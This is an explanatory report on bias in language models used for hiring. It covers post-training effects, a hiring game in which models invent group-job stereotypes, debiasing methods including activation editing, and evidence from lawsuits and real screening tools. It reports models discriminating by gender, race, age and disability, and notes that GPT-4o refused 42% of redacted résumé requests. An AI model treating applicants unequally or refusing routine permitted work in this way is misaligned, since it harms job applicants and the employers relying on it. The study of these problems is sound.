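Much of the increase in women's advantage that Wang, Shen and Thaler measured may have little to do with gender. The pre-trained models chose almost at random and hardly responded to qualifications. Post-training made education, experience, grades and skills count for 3.4 to 4.5 times as much, while women's advantage became about five times as large. If a model has a slight preference for women, that preference will affect more decisions once the model chooses less randomly, even if the preference itself hasn't changed.

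Expressing each effect in years of education is one way to allow for this. Being a woman was equivalent to about 1.2 extra years of education before post-training and about 1.3 afterwards. Measured against the other qualifications, women's advantage grew by between 16% and 48%. The disability penalty shrank from 1.6 years of education to 0.9. Disabled applicants still lose to otherwise identical rivals more often after post-training than before, so the penalty is worse for them in practice. But those more frequent losses are weak evidence that post-training gave the models a stronger bias against disabled candidates.

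*Monocultural Biases* compared ten other models before and after post-training, using names to indicate gender and race and graduation dates to indicate age. The clearest result was that the post-trained versions were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, with eight of the ten models shifting in this direction. In the Olmo models, the shift arose during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. That stage also brought the largest improvement in judging qualifications, so here too a bias grew as the model became better at the task.

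Post-training therefore doesn't help every disadvantaged group. Wang, Shen and Thaler suggest that disabled people fare worse because the training material covers them less. They examined about 110,000 safety-related examples used to post-train Olmo 3. Content advocating equality for disabled people was 34% less common than content advocating gender equality and 40% less common than content advocating racial equality. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three groups in one model family's data.

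Other studies find that post-training changes very little. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that training on human preferences didn't meaningfully alter covert bias, including models' reactions to African American English. Yahia and colleagues found that most stereotyped associations survived post-training. These results don't necessarily conflict with the hiring studies, because a model can assign a higher probability to "he" than "she" after "engineer" and still choose the woman when it compares two engineers' résumés.

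### An accident or a predictable result?

People who follow this research disagree about whether the leaning towards women and minority candidates is an accident. Some argue that it is roughly what companies' incentives would produce. Academics and journalists are more likely to attack a company whose model disadvantages women or Black applicants than one whose model disadvantages white men. A company worried about its reputation might therefore accept a model that errs on the side of women and minority candidates. The company would also have little reason to want the model to discuss race or gender in its explanations, which would fit Karvonen and Marks's finding that the explanations didn't mention them.

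Others think the bias is an unintended by-product of training. Educated people who write online tend to lean left, so training a model to sound educated and harmless may also teach it their attitudes. Or developers may have expected models to favour white men and overcorrected because their methods are crude. In either case, companies would have good reason to remove the bias, since many countries prohibit hiring discrimination in both directions and customers who use the models could face legal claims.

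The penalties for disabled and older applicants are evidence against a general policy of favouring disadvantaged groups. They are consistent with the bias being an unintended by-product, but also with a company concentrating on the biases most likely to attract press coverage. It is harder to argue that developers overcorrected for an existing bias, because the pre-trained models in Wang, Shen and Thaler's study didn't favour men or white candidates, although developers may have expected them to.

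xAI's Grok reportedly treats groups alike in dilemmas about whose life to save, which some people take as evidence that other companies train the bias into their models. But in Arcuschin and colleagues' hiring tests, Grok 4.1 Fast favoured Black candidates about as much as its competitors did. To settle the dispute, we would need the companies' records of which biases they measured before release and what they did about them.

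### Learning a stereotype on the job

A model can also develop a bias after training. Wu and colleagues, at Princeton and the University of Chicago, showed this with a hiring game from psychology. They presented the study at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, according to Recruiting News Network.

The model plays a hiring consultant in the fictional Toma City. In each of 40 rounds, it sees one vacancy and four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), with no other information about them. After choosing one, it is told whether the hire succeeded and earns a point if so. The 20 jobs fall into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model isn't told this.

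Suppose the model happens to choose a Tufa as its first doctor. The hire will probably succeed, so the model chooses a Tufa for the next medical job too. The chance that five such hires all succeed is 59%. Each success adds to the evidence about Tufas, but the model learns nothing about how the other groups would have done. It can end up with a good record of Tufa doctors and no reason to try an Aima, who would have done just as well.

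To measure the sorting, the researchers calculated how evenly each group's hires were spread over the four types of job:

stratification = 2 − average over groups of *H*, where *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of a group's hires that went to each type. *H* is 2 for a group spread evenly over all four types and 0 for a group confined to one. The index therefore runs from 0 (no sorting) to 2 (complete sorting), and would be 1 if every group were split equally between two types.

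| Who made the choices | Stratification |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning in writing first | 0.89 |
| Average of the most advanced models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above 0 because 40 hires rarely divide evenly. Newer and larger models sorted more than their predecessors, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored over eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku. More capable models may be quicker to detect patterns in past results, including those due only to chance.

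The models lost no points by sticking with one group, since every choice had the same 90% chance of success. But they learned no better when the groups really differed. In a follow-up with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each group was best at one type of job, with success rates ranging from 75% to 90%. Afterwards, the models named the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

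The clearest evidence for the role of early success comes from a version in which only 10% of hires succeeded. Frequent failures gave the models a reason to try other groups, and sorting generally fell. When the models answered directly, GPT-4o's score dropped below that of random assignment, though Llama 4 Maverick's stayed high at 1.23.

### Were the stereotypes really new?

The models might have associated the invented names with certain jobs from the start. To check, Wu and colleagues collected 400 first choices from each model, made before any feedback. The scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, and the researchers concluded that the models had no prior associations because every score was below 0.25, the score for random assignment. That comparison is too lenient because the 0.25 comes from games of 40 hires, and chance produces much less unevenness in 400. Random assignment would score only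 about 0.02 if the 400 choices were independent and spread equally over the groups.

Repeating the game gives better evidence. If the names had driven the sorting, each group should have ended up in similar jobs every time, but for most models the assignments varied between runs about as much as they did between people. When Claude Sonnet 4 answered directly, however, its assignments were more alike from run to run. Its first choices had also been the most uneven, so prior associations may have contributed to its very high score.

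When the researchers used real labels (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and jobs stereotypically associated with each group, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again showed a strong tendency to assign different groups to different jobs. This time the assignments varied much less from run to run, which suggests that the models were mostly applying stereotypes they already had. Because there are also familiar stereotypes about gender, these may matter more than early results when a model chooses between men and women, though the study didn't test this.

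Learning on the job would matter most for a hiring system that remembers how earlier hires turned out. Real employers may wait months to find out, and they never see how the people they rejected would have done.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test all three explanations on one open model by changing its training text, its post-training and the feedback it receives. They would give every version the same matched pairs for jobs held mostly by men and for jobs held mostly by women.

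| What the researchers change | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the training text so that each occupation appears equally often with men and women | Women's advantage no longer depends on who usually does the job |
| Leave material about gender and equality out of post-training, but keep the rest | The general leaning towards women shrinks, while the model still judges qualifications well |
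| Tell the model how each hire turned out, with success decided at random | New links between groups and jobs appear only with feedback, and differ from run to run |

Combining two versions of the text with two versions of the post-training gives four models, and testing each with and without feedback gives eight conditions. Comparing two post-trained models would also avoid the main weakness of the before-and-after studies, because both models would be able to judge a résumé.

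None of the studies described here has done all of this. An easier first step would be to run a hiring test on the copies of Olmo 3 that its developers saved after each stage of post-training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used these copies to trace a preference for harmless options. In one version of the model, the preference appeared when training began to use pairs of better and worse chat answers. It never appeared in another version, where the equivalent stage used ranked answers to reasoning problems. Researchers who found the stage at which a gender bias appears would therefore still have to change the examples used in that stage to find out which ones cause it.

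## What reduces the bias?

Hiding a candidate's gender from a model works better than telling the model to ignore it. But a model can often infer gender from the rest of an application, so removing the name isn't enough. Editing a model's internal signals has produced some of the largest reductions in bias, but it hasn't worked on every model, and employers can't do it with most commercial models.

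### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest remedy to apply is an extra sentence or two in the prompt. The Bocconi researchers found that asking for neutrality did little and that telling models to favour women overcorrected. The Japanese study *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested a more forceful instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name.

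The researchers took 60 American résumés from finance and healthcare and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in the standard Japanese format. Five models scored each résumé under 12 men's and 12 women's names, for a senior role such as finance manager and a junior one such as secretary. Women scored 0.162 points higher than men on a ten-point scale without the instruction and 0.137 points higher with it. The effect size fell from 0.38 to 0.29 for GPT-4o, from 0.31 to 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.15 to 0.08 for DeepSeek-V3, but rose from 0.07 to 0.13 for Llama 3.3 70B. With the instruction, all five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, still significantly favoured women.

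The researchers conclude that the instruction failed, but their data don't rule out a modest benefit. In their main analysis, they estimate that it reduced women's advantage by 0.023 points, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021. The instruction could therefore have removed about two fifths of the bias or none of it.

Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, had more success with longer instructions. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o 70 yes-or-no requests in English and Dutch, such as whether to approve a loan, grant a visa or make a job offer. They varied the person's gender, age and ethnic or national background, either stating them or using a name to suggest gender and background. The table, calculated from their regression, shows a woman's chance of a "yes" before any fairness instruction, when a comparable man's chance is 50%. Again, "n.s."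 means not significant.

| | English, gender stated | English, name only | Dutch, gender stated | Dutch, name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.8% | 51.1% (n.s.) | 56.8% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 52.7% | 50.2% (n.s.) | 52.3% | 50.4% (n.s.) |

The researchers then tried five instructions. One set out rules of equal treatment, one stressed the harm a biased decision could do, and one told the model it was an expert in unbiased decisions. The fourth combined the rules with the expert role, and the fifth added step-by-step guidance to the fourth. The fifth worked best, reducing the gap between the most and least favoured groups by an average of 27.7%, which would shrink a 10-point gap to about 7 points.

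That figure combines gender, age and background, so the reduction for gender alone could be larger or smaller. It may also be slightly too high, because the best of five instructions probably came out ahead partly by chance. Across all five instructions, the average reduction was 14.6% when the prompt stated gender and background but only 8.9% when a name suggested them, as it would in most job applications.

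A fairness instruction can also appear to work when it has made the model useless by causing it to accept or reject nearly everyone. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested two very small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, for racial bias. Telling Gemma not to discriminate more than doubled its bias in hiring. Telling it that ignoring demographic characteristics was "very important" reduced its bias to zero, because it rejected everyone. Llama became less biased by accepting almost everyone. Larger models may follow such instructions better, but anyone testing an instruction should check the overall callback rate as well as the gap between racial groups.

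Even a carefully worded instruction can fail to prevent bias. Karvonen and Marks used four instructions, one of which explicitly warned against favouring any group, including a disadvantaged one. When they made the prompts more realistic, gaps between groups still appeared on average across the four.

Asking a model to explain its decisions doesn't reliably reduce bias either. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, neither a request for reasons nor a statement about diversity and fairness consistently reduced bias, but the study measured bias as one minus a p-value, which is a poor guide to how much the gaps changed. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. Tan and colleagues measured the gaps directly in 18 models. When they asked for a short explanation first, the average gap between the most and least favoured groups rose slightly,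 from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in head-to-head comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in shortlisting, although it shrank in some models.

### Removing names and pronouns

The Japanese researchers also used software to replace every name with a placeholder. Women's advantage was 0.139 points with names and almost nothing without them. This result was inevitable, because the two versions differed only in the name and became identical once it was removed. The experiment shows that the software found all the names, but not that removing names would be enough with real résumés, which can differ in other ways.

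GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, apparently because its safety filter reacted to the missing name. An employer would need to check for such refusals before relying on the software.

The rest of a résumé can still reveal gender. Tan and colleagues removed all personal details from a set of résumés, then added them back one kind at a time and asked Gemini 3 Flash to guess the applicant's gender. They measured accuracy with F1, which runs from 0 to 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

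| Personal details in the résumé | Accuracy in guessing gender |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies | 0.98 |

The languages listed on a résumé revealed almost nothing about gender but were enough to identify ethnicity. The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped details, such as baking for women and building computers for men, so a typical résumé would probably be harder to classify. An employer could delete hobbies without losing much useful information, but languages and volunteering may be relevant to the job.

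In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel found that real applications also reveal gender after redaction. They took 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy and replaced names, pronouns and other obvious cues with neutral wording. They then trained a program to predict gender from the remaining text. Given one random application from a woman and one from a man, the program could tell which was the woman's about 81% of the time, compared with 99.6% before redaction and 50% for guessing. These applications included essays, transcripts and recommendation letters, which probably contain more clues than a résumé alone.

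Some clues to an applicant's gender or race are hard to remove without losing useful information. The name of a women's college reveals gender, but the degree is a qualification. Karvonen and Marks produced racial gaps in models' decisions on anonymous résumés by adding only a college alumni group, and the Bocconi researchers could often infer gender from wording alone. Redaction is still worth doing, because a model that can infer gender won't necessarily use it, and a weaker clue may have less effect.

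Rewording the job advertisement might also reduce the bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested six small models and found that words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores, while words about cooperation partly reversed the effect. The job titles changed along with the wording, for example from "Regional Director" to "Patient Care Coordinator", so stereotypes about the jobs may explain some of the difference. In a further test, the researchers identified the explicit demographic label in the candidate's profile as the main cause of the bias, so removing that label is likely to help more than rewording the advertisement.

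### Changing the procedure

An employer that uses a model to compare two candidates can run each comparison in both orders and treat conflicting answers as a tie. This removes position bias but leaves any gender bias in place. For GPT-4o-mini, Yin and colleagues' figures imply that about 86% of pairs would end in a tie, while the woman would win about 12% and the man about 2%. Breaking the ties at random would give women about 55% of the places, the same share as without the procedure.

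Scoring candidates separately avoids the problem of order and allows ties. *Can AI Judge You?* compared six ways of asking for a judgment, using 210 résumés for 14 roles. In general, numerical scores reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did, while the order of the résumés affected comparisons. The study found little or no name bias in any of its four models, so it is better evidence about how well each format reflects qualifications than about which format reduces bias.

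Separate scoring doesn't guarantee fairness, however. Tan and colleagues found gaps of similar size whether models scored résumés separately or compared each one with a neutral version in both orders. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups under separate scoring, but Indian and Malay women ranked above men from the same groups under comparison.

Fixed criteria limit what a model can take into account. Isley and colleagues tested this approach for programs that learn from past decisions, as Amazon's recruiting tool did. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which ran from 4 to 20, as correct, then simulated biased officers by adding an average of *b* points to men's scores and subtracting *b* from women's. A program trained on these altered scores should have a bias of

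bias = baseline bias + 2*b* × *g*

Here *g* measures how strongly the program's information reveals gender. It is how much the estimated probability that an applicant is a man rises when the researchers change the application's gender cues from female to male. For a program that used the full text, *g* was 0.912, and the baseline was 0.67 points in favour of women. If *b* is 1, the formula gives −0.67 + 2 × 1 × 0.912, or about 1.15 points in favour of men.

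The researchers then replaced the text with 396 criteria chosen with the admissions staff, such as grades, work experience and the strength of recommendations. GPT-5 models scored each application on these criteria, and the researchers trained a program on the scores. Changing a name or pronoun should barely affect the scores, so *g* should be close to zero and the program should pick up little of the past bias. This program had almost no bias in matched pairs. When the simulated advantage for men was largest, the program that used the full text admitted almost no women, while the share of women admitted under the fixed criteria stayed stable.

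This is strong evidence for using fixed criteria where past decisions were biased, but weaker evidence for using them when an employer asks a general-purpose model to judge applicants without training it on past decisions. Most of the criteria (335 of 396) concerned academic records, which leave little room for opinion. A model could still be biased when it scores something vaguer, such as leadership. Biased past decisions can also distort how much each criterion counts. If women do more public service and past officers undervalued women, the program may learn to undervalue public service.

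### Editing the model's internal signals

Karvonen and Marks tried to stop models from using race and gender at all. They looked for the pattern in a model's activations, its internal lists of numbers, that distinguishes men from women, then adjusted every résumé to the same neutral value on that pattern. For gender, the method has four steps at each layer of the model:

1. Run the model on many invented scenarios about men and women, and average the activations for each group.
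2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number by its standard deviation, so that numbers that vary a lot anyway count for less. Rescale the result to length 1. This gives the gender direction, *u*.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint, *m*.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move its activations, *h*, along *u* until they reach the midpoint:

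*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u* − *m*) × *u*

Suppose the activations consist of only two numbers. The average is (0, 0) for men and (6, 8) for women, and both numbers have a standard deviation of 2. The scaled difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *u* is (0.6, 0.8). Men's average lies at 0 along this direction and women's at 10, so *m* is 5.

Suppose a résumé produces (10, 5) under the name Sarah Becker. Its position along *u* is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10, which is 5 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) and leaves (7, 1). If the same résumé produces (4, −3) under the name Scott Becker, its position is 0, which is 5 below the midpoint, so the edit adds (3, 4) and the result is again (7, 1). The rest of the model then receives the same numbers for both versions. In a real model, the two versions would also differ in other ways, so the edit wouldn't make them identical.

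Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for race and gender together, at every layer and every position in the text. They tested it on four open models that had become more biased with more realistic prompts. The remaining gaps were usually under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. Mistral Small 24B was the best test for gender because it had favoured women by 6.8 points before the edit, while the Gemma models had gender gaps of only 0.3 to 2.6 points.

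The researchers also checked the models' general ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model | MMLU score, before and after | Callback rate with realistic prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

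The loss of ability was small except in Gemma 3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in callback rates mainly to correcting the bias, but this can't explain the whole increase in Gemma 3 12B's rate. Before the edit, it called back roughly 60% of Black women, the group it favoured most, if its racial and gender gaps simply add up. Afterwards it called back 67% of all candidates, so the edit also made it more lenient. MMLU doesn't test whether a model can still recognize the better of two applicants, which an employer would want to check.

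### Why editing doesn't always work

Nguyen and Tan got weaker results with a related method. They looked for the part of a model's activations that encodes race by testing which part they could swap between two applicants to get the same decision as swapping the applicants' names. In Gemma 2B, this part had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions. Replacing each applicant's values in that part with the average over all races reduced bias by 58% in college admissions and 38% in hiring. In Llama 3.2 3B, the method reduced bias by 32% in admissions but failed in hiring.

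The edit also transferred poorly between prompt formats. The version Nguyen and Tan developed for admissions reduced Gemma's bias in hiring decisions by 63%. But when they presented the same kind of admissions profile as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edited model accepted only about 4% of applicants, down from 41%.

Transfer worked better for Karvonen and Marks, who found their directions in invented scenarios and applied them successfully to real résumés. They used larger models and changed one direction per attribute throughout the model, while Nguyen and Tan changed hundreds of dimensions at a single layer. Any of these differences might explain the better results. Both teams found that removing a signal completely could be worse than moving it to an average. Complete removal left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers and made Gemma 2B reject every job applicant.

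An edit can also change what a model does without removing the information about gender. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports an experiment that added a direction to Llama 2 7B's activations to push it towards words for the other gender. The model usually switched, but a separate program's accuracy at identifying the original gender rose from 78% to 99%. A more thorough method reduced this accuracy to 63%, but it also reduced accuracy at identifying the person's profession by 6.7 percentage points. These figures don't apply directly to Karvonen and Marks's method, which moves activations to a midpoint instead of adding a direction, but they suggest that removing more of the information about gender can also remove information relevant to the job.

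All these edits need access to a model's activations. Employers can get this with an open model that they run themselves, but not through the usual paid access to models such as GPT or Claude. The companies that make those models would have to do the editing.

### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

A remedy that makes a model treat matched pairs alike won't necessarily make it select equal shares of women and men. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for 50 places, and 30 of the women and 20 of the men are qualified. Under equal treatment, the model would select those 50 people. To select equal shares, it would have to choose 25 women and 25 men, so five unqualified men would replace five qualified women.

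Isley and colleagues object to methods that remove everything statistically related to gender from applicants' data. If women in the pool have better grades, such a method removes part of that advantage as if it were information about gender. Karvonen and Marks's edit should be less likely to do this, because they found the gender direction by changing the person's gender in otherwise similar scenarios, where qualifications didn't depend on gender.

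Equal treatment can have drawbacks when a model lacks important information. An employer could score every application once as a man's and once as a woman's, then use the average. This guarantees equal treatment of the two versions and works with any model. But when Isley and colleagues tried it with the program that used the full text, it admitted fewer women and a less academically prepared class than the program based on fixed criteria did.

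This seems to be because the program's original 0.67-point preference for women partly made up for academic strengths that it couldn't read from the text. The preference disappeared when the researchers also gave the program the 396 criteria. Averaging removed the preference without supplying the missing information. When a bias comes from missing information, supplying that information is a better remedy than averaging.

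## What do these findings mean for employers, applicants and the law?

A model's bias can affect real hiring decisions, because people who see its recommendations tend to follow them. The number of women or men who lose a job as a result is much less certain. In most simulations the model's answer is final, but in a company a recruiter may overrule it, later interviews may matter more, and some people never apply. The best evidence from tools in actual use is about race.

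### Do recruiters correct a biased model?

Surveys give different impressions of how often a person reviews applications before they are rejected. In one that the University of Washington cites, 80% of organizations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. In another, which Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, half of employers said their tools rejected up to 50% of applications before anyone saw them.

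*No Thoughts Just AI*, a study Wilson, Sim and colleagues presented in October 2025, tested whether human review removes a model's bias. It covered only race, and all the candidates were men. The researchers recruited 528 people online to screen applicants for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, participants saw two white candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates, all about equally qualified, plus one unqualified candidate. They had four minutes to pick three people to interview, so anyone who left out the unqualified candidate had to favour one race.

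Participants first chose without help, then made three more selections with recommendations they believed came from an AI but which the researchers had set. The table gives the study's regression estimates of how often participants picked more white candidates than others.

| Recommended candidates | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| One of each race | 49% | 54% |
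| Mostly white | 75% | 70% |
| Mostly non-white | 25% | 23% |
| Only white | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white | 9% | 14% |

When about three quarters of the AI's recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured that group about as often. They resisted slightly when the AI recommended only candidates of one race. The recommendations also swayed people who later said the advice was poor.

Participants lost nothing by following the advice, because the candidates were equally good. The experiment shows that people let an AI break ties, but not that they would pass over a clearly better candidate. Some participants weren't reading closely, since they picked the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials, which the researchers excluded. The "mostly white" recommendations were also more biased than most chat models are on gender. Their rates of about 75% came from the embedding models in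 Wilson and Caliskan's earlier study, and were much further from an even split than the 56.9% preference for women in Rozado's CV experiment. Recruiters might adopt a small bias just as readily, and it would be harder to notice, but this experiment didn't test that.

According to the university's summary, bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, the word-pairing test that Bai and colleagues adapted for models. The paper's evidence is weaker. Taking the test first changed how participants' choices varied between high-paid and low-paid jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. In the comparison involving Asian candidates, the change came from participants choosing them less often for low-paid jobs. An employer shouldn't rely on such a test to protect applicants from a biased model.

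### Who decides not to apply

Using a model to evaluate applications can also change the outcome if it leads people not to apply. In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026) asked participants in an online experiment to write an application and then decide whether to submit it. Submitting meant competing for a high payment, while not submitting brought a safe one. Each participant made this decision for four types of evaluator: a human, ChatGPT, a human advised by ChatGPT, and ChatGPT advised by a human.

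Women's application rate was 4.6 percentage points lower when ChatGPT alone evaluated applications than when a human alone did, and men's was 3.2 points lower. Arrangements that combined the two also discouraged applications. Most of the drop came from participants who had avoided competition in an earlier task. Women in this group applied least often, yet ChatGPT gave their applications the best evaluations of any group.

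A model that favours women does little to help women it deters from applying. An audit of the model's decisions would miss these women, because it covers only people who applied. Hiding applicants' gender from the evaluators had no detectable effect on who applied.

Irlenbusch and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a field study by Avery and colleagues, in which the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled women's share of the top applicants for technology jobs, apparently mainly because women expected an AI to be less prejudiced than a person. Those applicants may also have drawn other conclusions about the employer from its use of AI, and a field study can't easily separate the two effects. The online experiment avoids that problem, but its stakes were much lower than those of a real job application, and women's and men's responses differed by only 1.4 points. AI screening may attract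 or deter women depending on what they have heard about the tool.

### Unequal treatment and unequal effect

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of an attribute such as sex or race, and claimants usually have to show intent. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group, even unintentionally, unless the employer can show that the practice is job-related and necessary.

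The usual first check for disparate impact is the impact ratio. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and a model advances 240 women and 320 men. The ratio is 24% ÷ 32% = 0.75, which is below the four-fifths guideline of 0.8. If the model had advanced 288 women, the ratio would be 0.90 and the employer would pass this check.

Passing the four-fifths rule doesn't prove that a hiring process is legal. Under the federal guidelines that contain the rule, a smaller difference can still count as disparate impact if it is statistically and practically significant. Small differences can also accumulate over several stages. If a résumé screen, a phone interview and a final interview each have a selection-rate ratio of 0.9, the ratio for the whole process is 0.9³, or about 0.73, which is below the rule's 0.8 threshold.

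The guideline also can't show why the rates differ. Suppose an employer tests its model on 1,000 matched pairs:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both versions advanced | 470 |
| Only the man advanced | 30 |
| Only the woman advanced | 10 |
| Neither advanced | 490 |

The model advances 50% of the men and 48% of the women, so the impact ratio is 0.96, well above 0.8. But the applicants in each pair differ only in gender, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.003, so the model is treating some applicants differently because of their gender, although the gap is only two percentage points.

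It is harder to say whether a court would call this disparate treatment, because the employer may not have known about it, let alone intended it. The employer would be in a weaker position if it had seen these results and kept using the model. A good overall ratio might not protect the employer, because the law protects individual applicants as well as groups.

A model could also fall well below 0.8 without responding to names, for example by rejecting everyone with a career break. Employers therefore need to run both checks separately for each kind of job, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out when jobs are combined.

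Correcting a low ratio by instructing a model to score women more generously could itself violate the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust employment test scores by sex or race.

Federal enforcement of disparate impact is now in doubt. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that such enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. But a memo can't repeal a statute, and applicants can still sue.

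### One tool, 150 employers

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, published in May 2026, describes a study of real decisions by one vendor's screening tool. The study covered 4 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,700 job postings at 150 employers. The tool labelled each application "recommend" or "do not recommend", and the employer saw the label.

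The tool passed the four-fifths guideline when the researchers combined all its recommendations. When they checked each position separately, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for positions where the tool recommended their group at less than four-fifths the rate of the most favoured group. If the tool had recommended these two groups as often as the most favoured group, another 40,000 of their applications would have advanced.

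The ratios don't compare equally qualified people, so some of the difference the article calls discrimination could come from applicants' experience or skills, which a matched-pair test would hold constant. The reported disparities are racial, and the tool may not have been a language model. For gender, the most useful result is the contrast between the two calculations, which shows in real data that pooling jobs can hide a disparity.

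The study also looked at what happens when many employers use the same tool. Suppose five employers each advance 20% of applicants, and the same people apply to all five.

| How the employers decide | Applicants who get no interview | Applicants who get five |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with results unrelated | 33% | 0.03% |
| With one model that gives the same answer every time | 80% | 20% |

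The average applicant gets one interview whether or not the employers share a model. If they do share one, a fifth of the applicants get all the interviews. If a slight gender bias then pushes Sarah Becker just below the cut-off, she misses out on all five jobs.

Real employers advertise different jobs and set different cut-offs, so one tool won't always produce the same result for an applicant. Stanford HAI nevertheless reports that the tools screened out the same people everywhere they applied. The evidence comes from a minority of applicants, since 3.4 million people submitted 4 million applications and at least about 80% of them therefore applied only once. Someone who is rejected repeatedly may also have weak qualifications for all the jobs, and may never learn that the employers shared a tool.

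### A vendor compares its own model with language models

An employer might hope to avoid bias by buying a specialized hiring model. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared one such model, Match Score, with nine language models and concluded that it was more accurate and fairer. All four researchers worked for Eightfold, which makes Match Score.

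They used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, and removed names and other personal details from the résumés. They counted a candidate as selected if the model's score was at or above its median. This table shows the lowest impact ratios for Match Score, for the two language models that did best on gender (GPT-4o and o3-mini) and for the one that did best on race (DeepSeek R1):

| Model | Gender | Race | Race and gender combined |
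|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| o3-mini | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

All nine language models met the guideline on gender, and GPT-4o and o3-mini had better ratios than Match Score, which selected 64.2% of women and 59.9% of men. Match Score did better on race, where eight of the nine language models had ratios below 0.8.

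Because the résumés were anonymous, the ratios don't show how the models respond to a woman's name. The candidates' actual qualifications may also have differed. The combined column probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because it reports the lowest of 14 groups' ratios, and the lowest of many uncertain estimates is often low partly by chance. A median cut-off also passes about half the applicants, and an employer that interviewed only one in twenty could see quite different ratios.

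The accuracy result needs similar caution. Given one successful and one unsuccessful candidate chosen at random, Match Score would rank the successful one higher 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best language models. But a candidate counted as "successful" if an employer had, for example, interviewed or hired them. If those employers had consulted Match Score, part of its accuracy would reflect its influence on their decisions.

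The study is a reason for employers to test a specialized model, but someone other than the vendor should do the testing. Fortune (2026) reported a proposed class action in which applicants allege that Eightfold broke consumer-reporting law by not letting them see and correct the information it held about them.

### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American case on who is responsible for a biased hiring tool. Workday sells recruiting software to thousands of employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023 after unsuccessfully applying for more than 100 jobs through its platform. According to Judge Lin's 2024 ruling (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*), he originally claimed that Workday's screening algorithms discriminated on the basis of race, age and disability.

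Workday argued that its customers make the hiring decisions. According to the law firm Akin, the court accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it. The judge rejected the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate, so the remaining theory is disparate impact.

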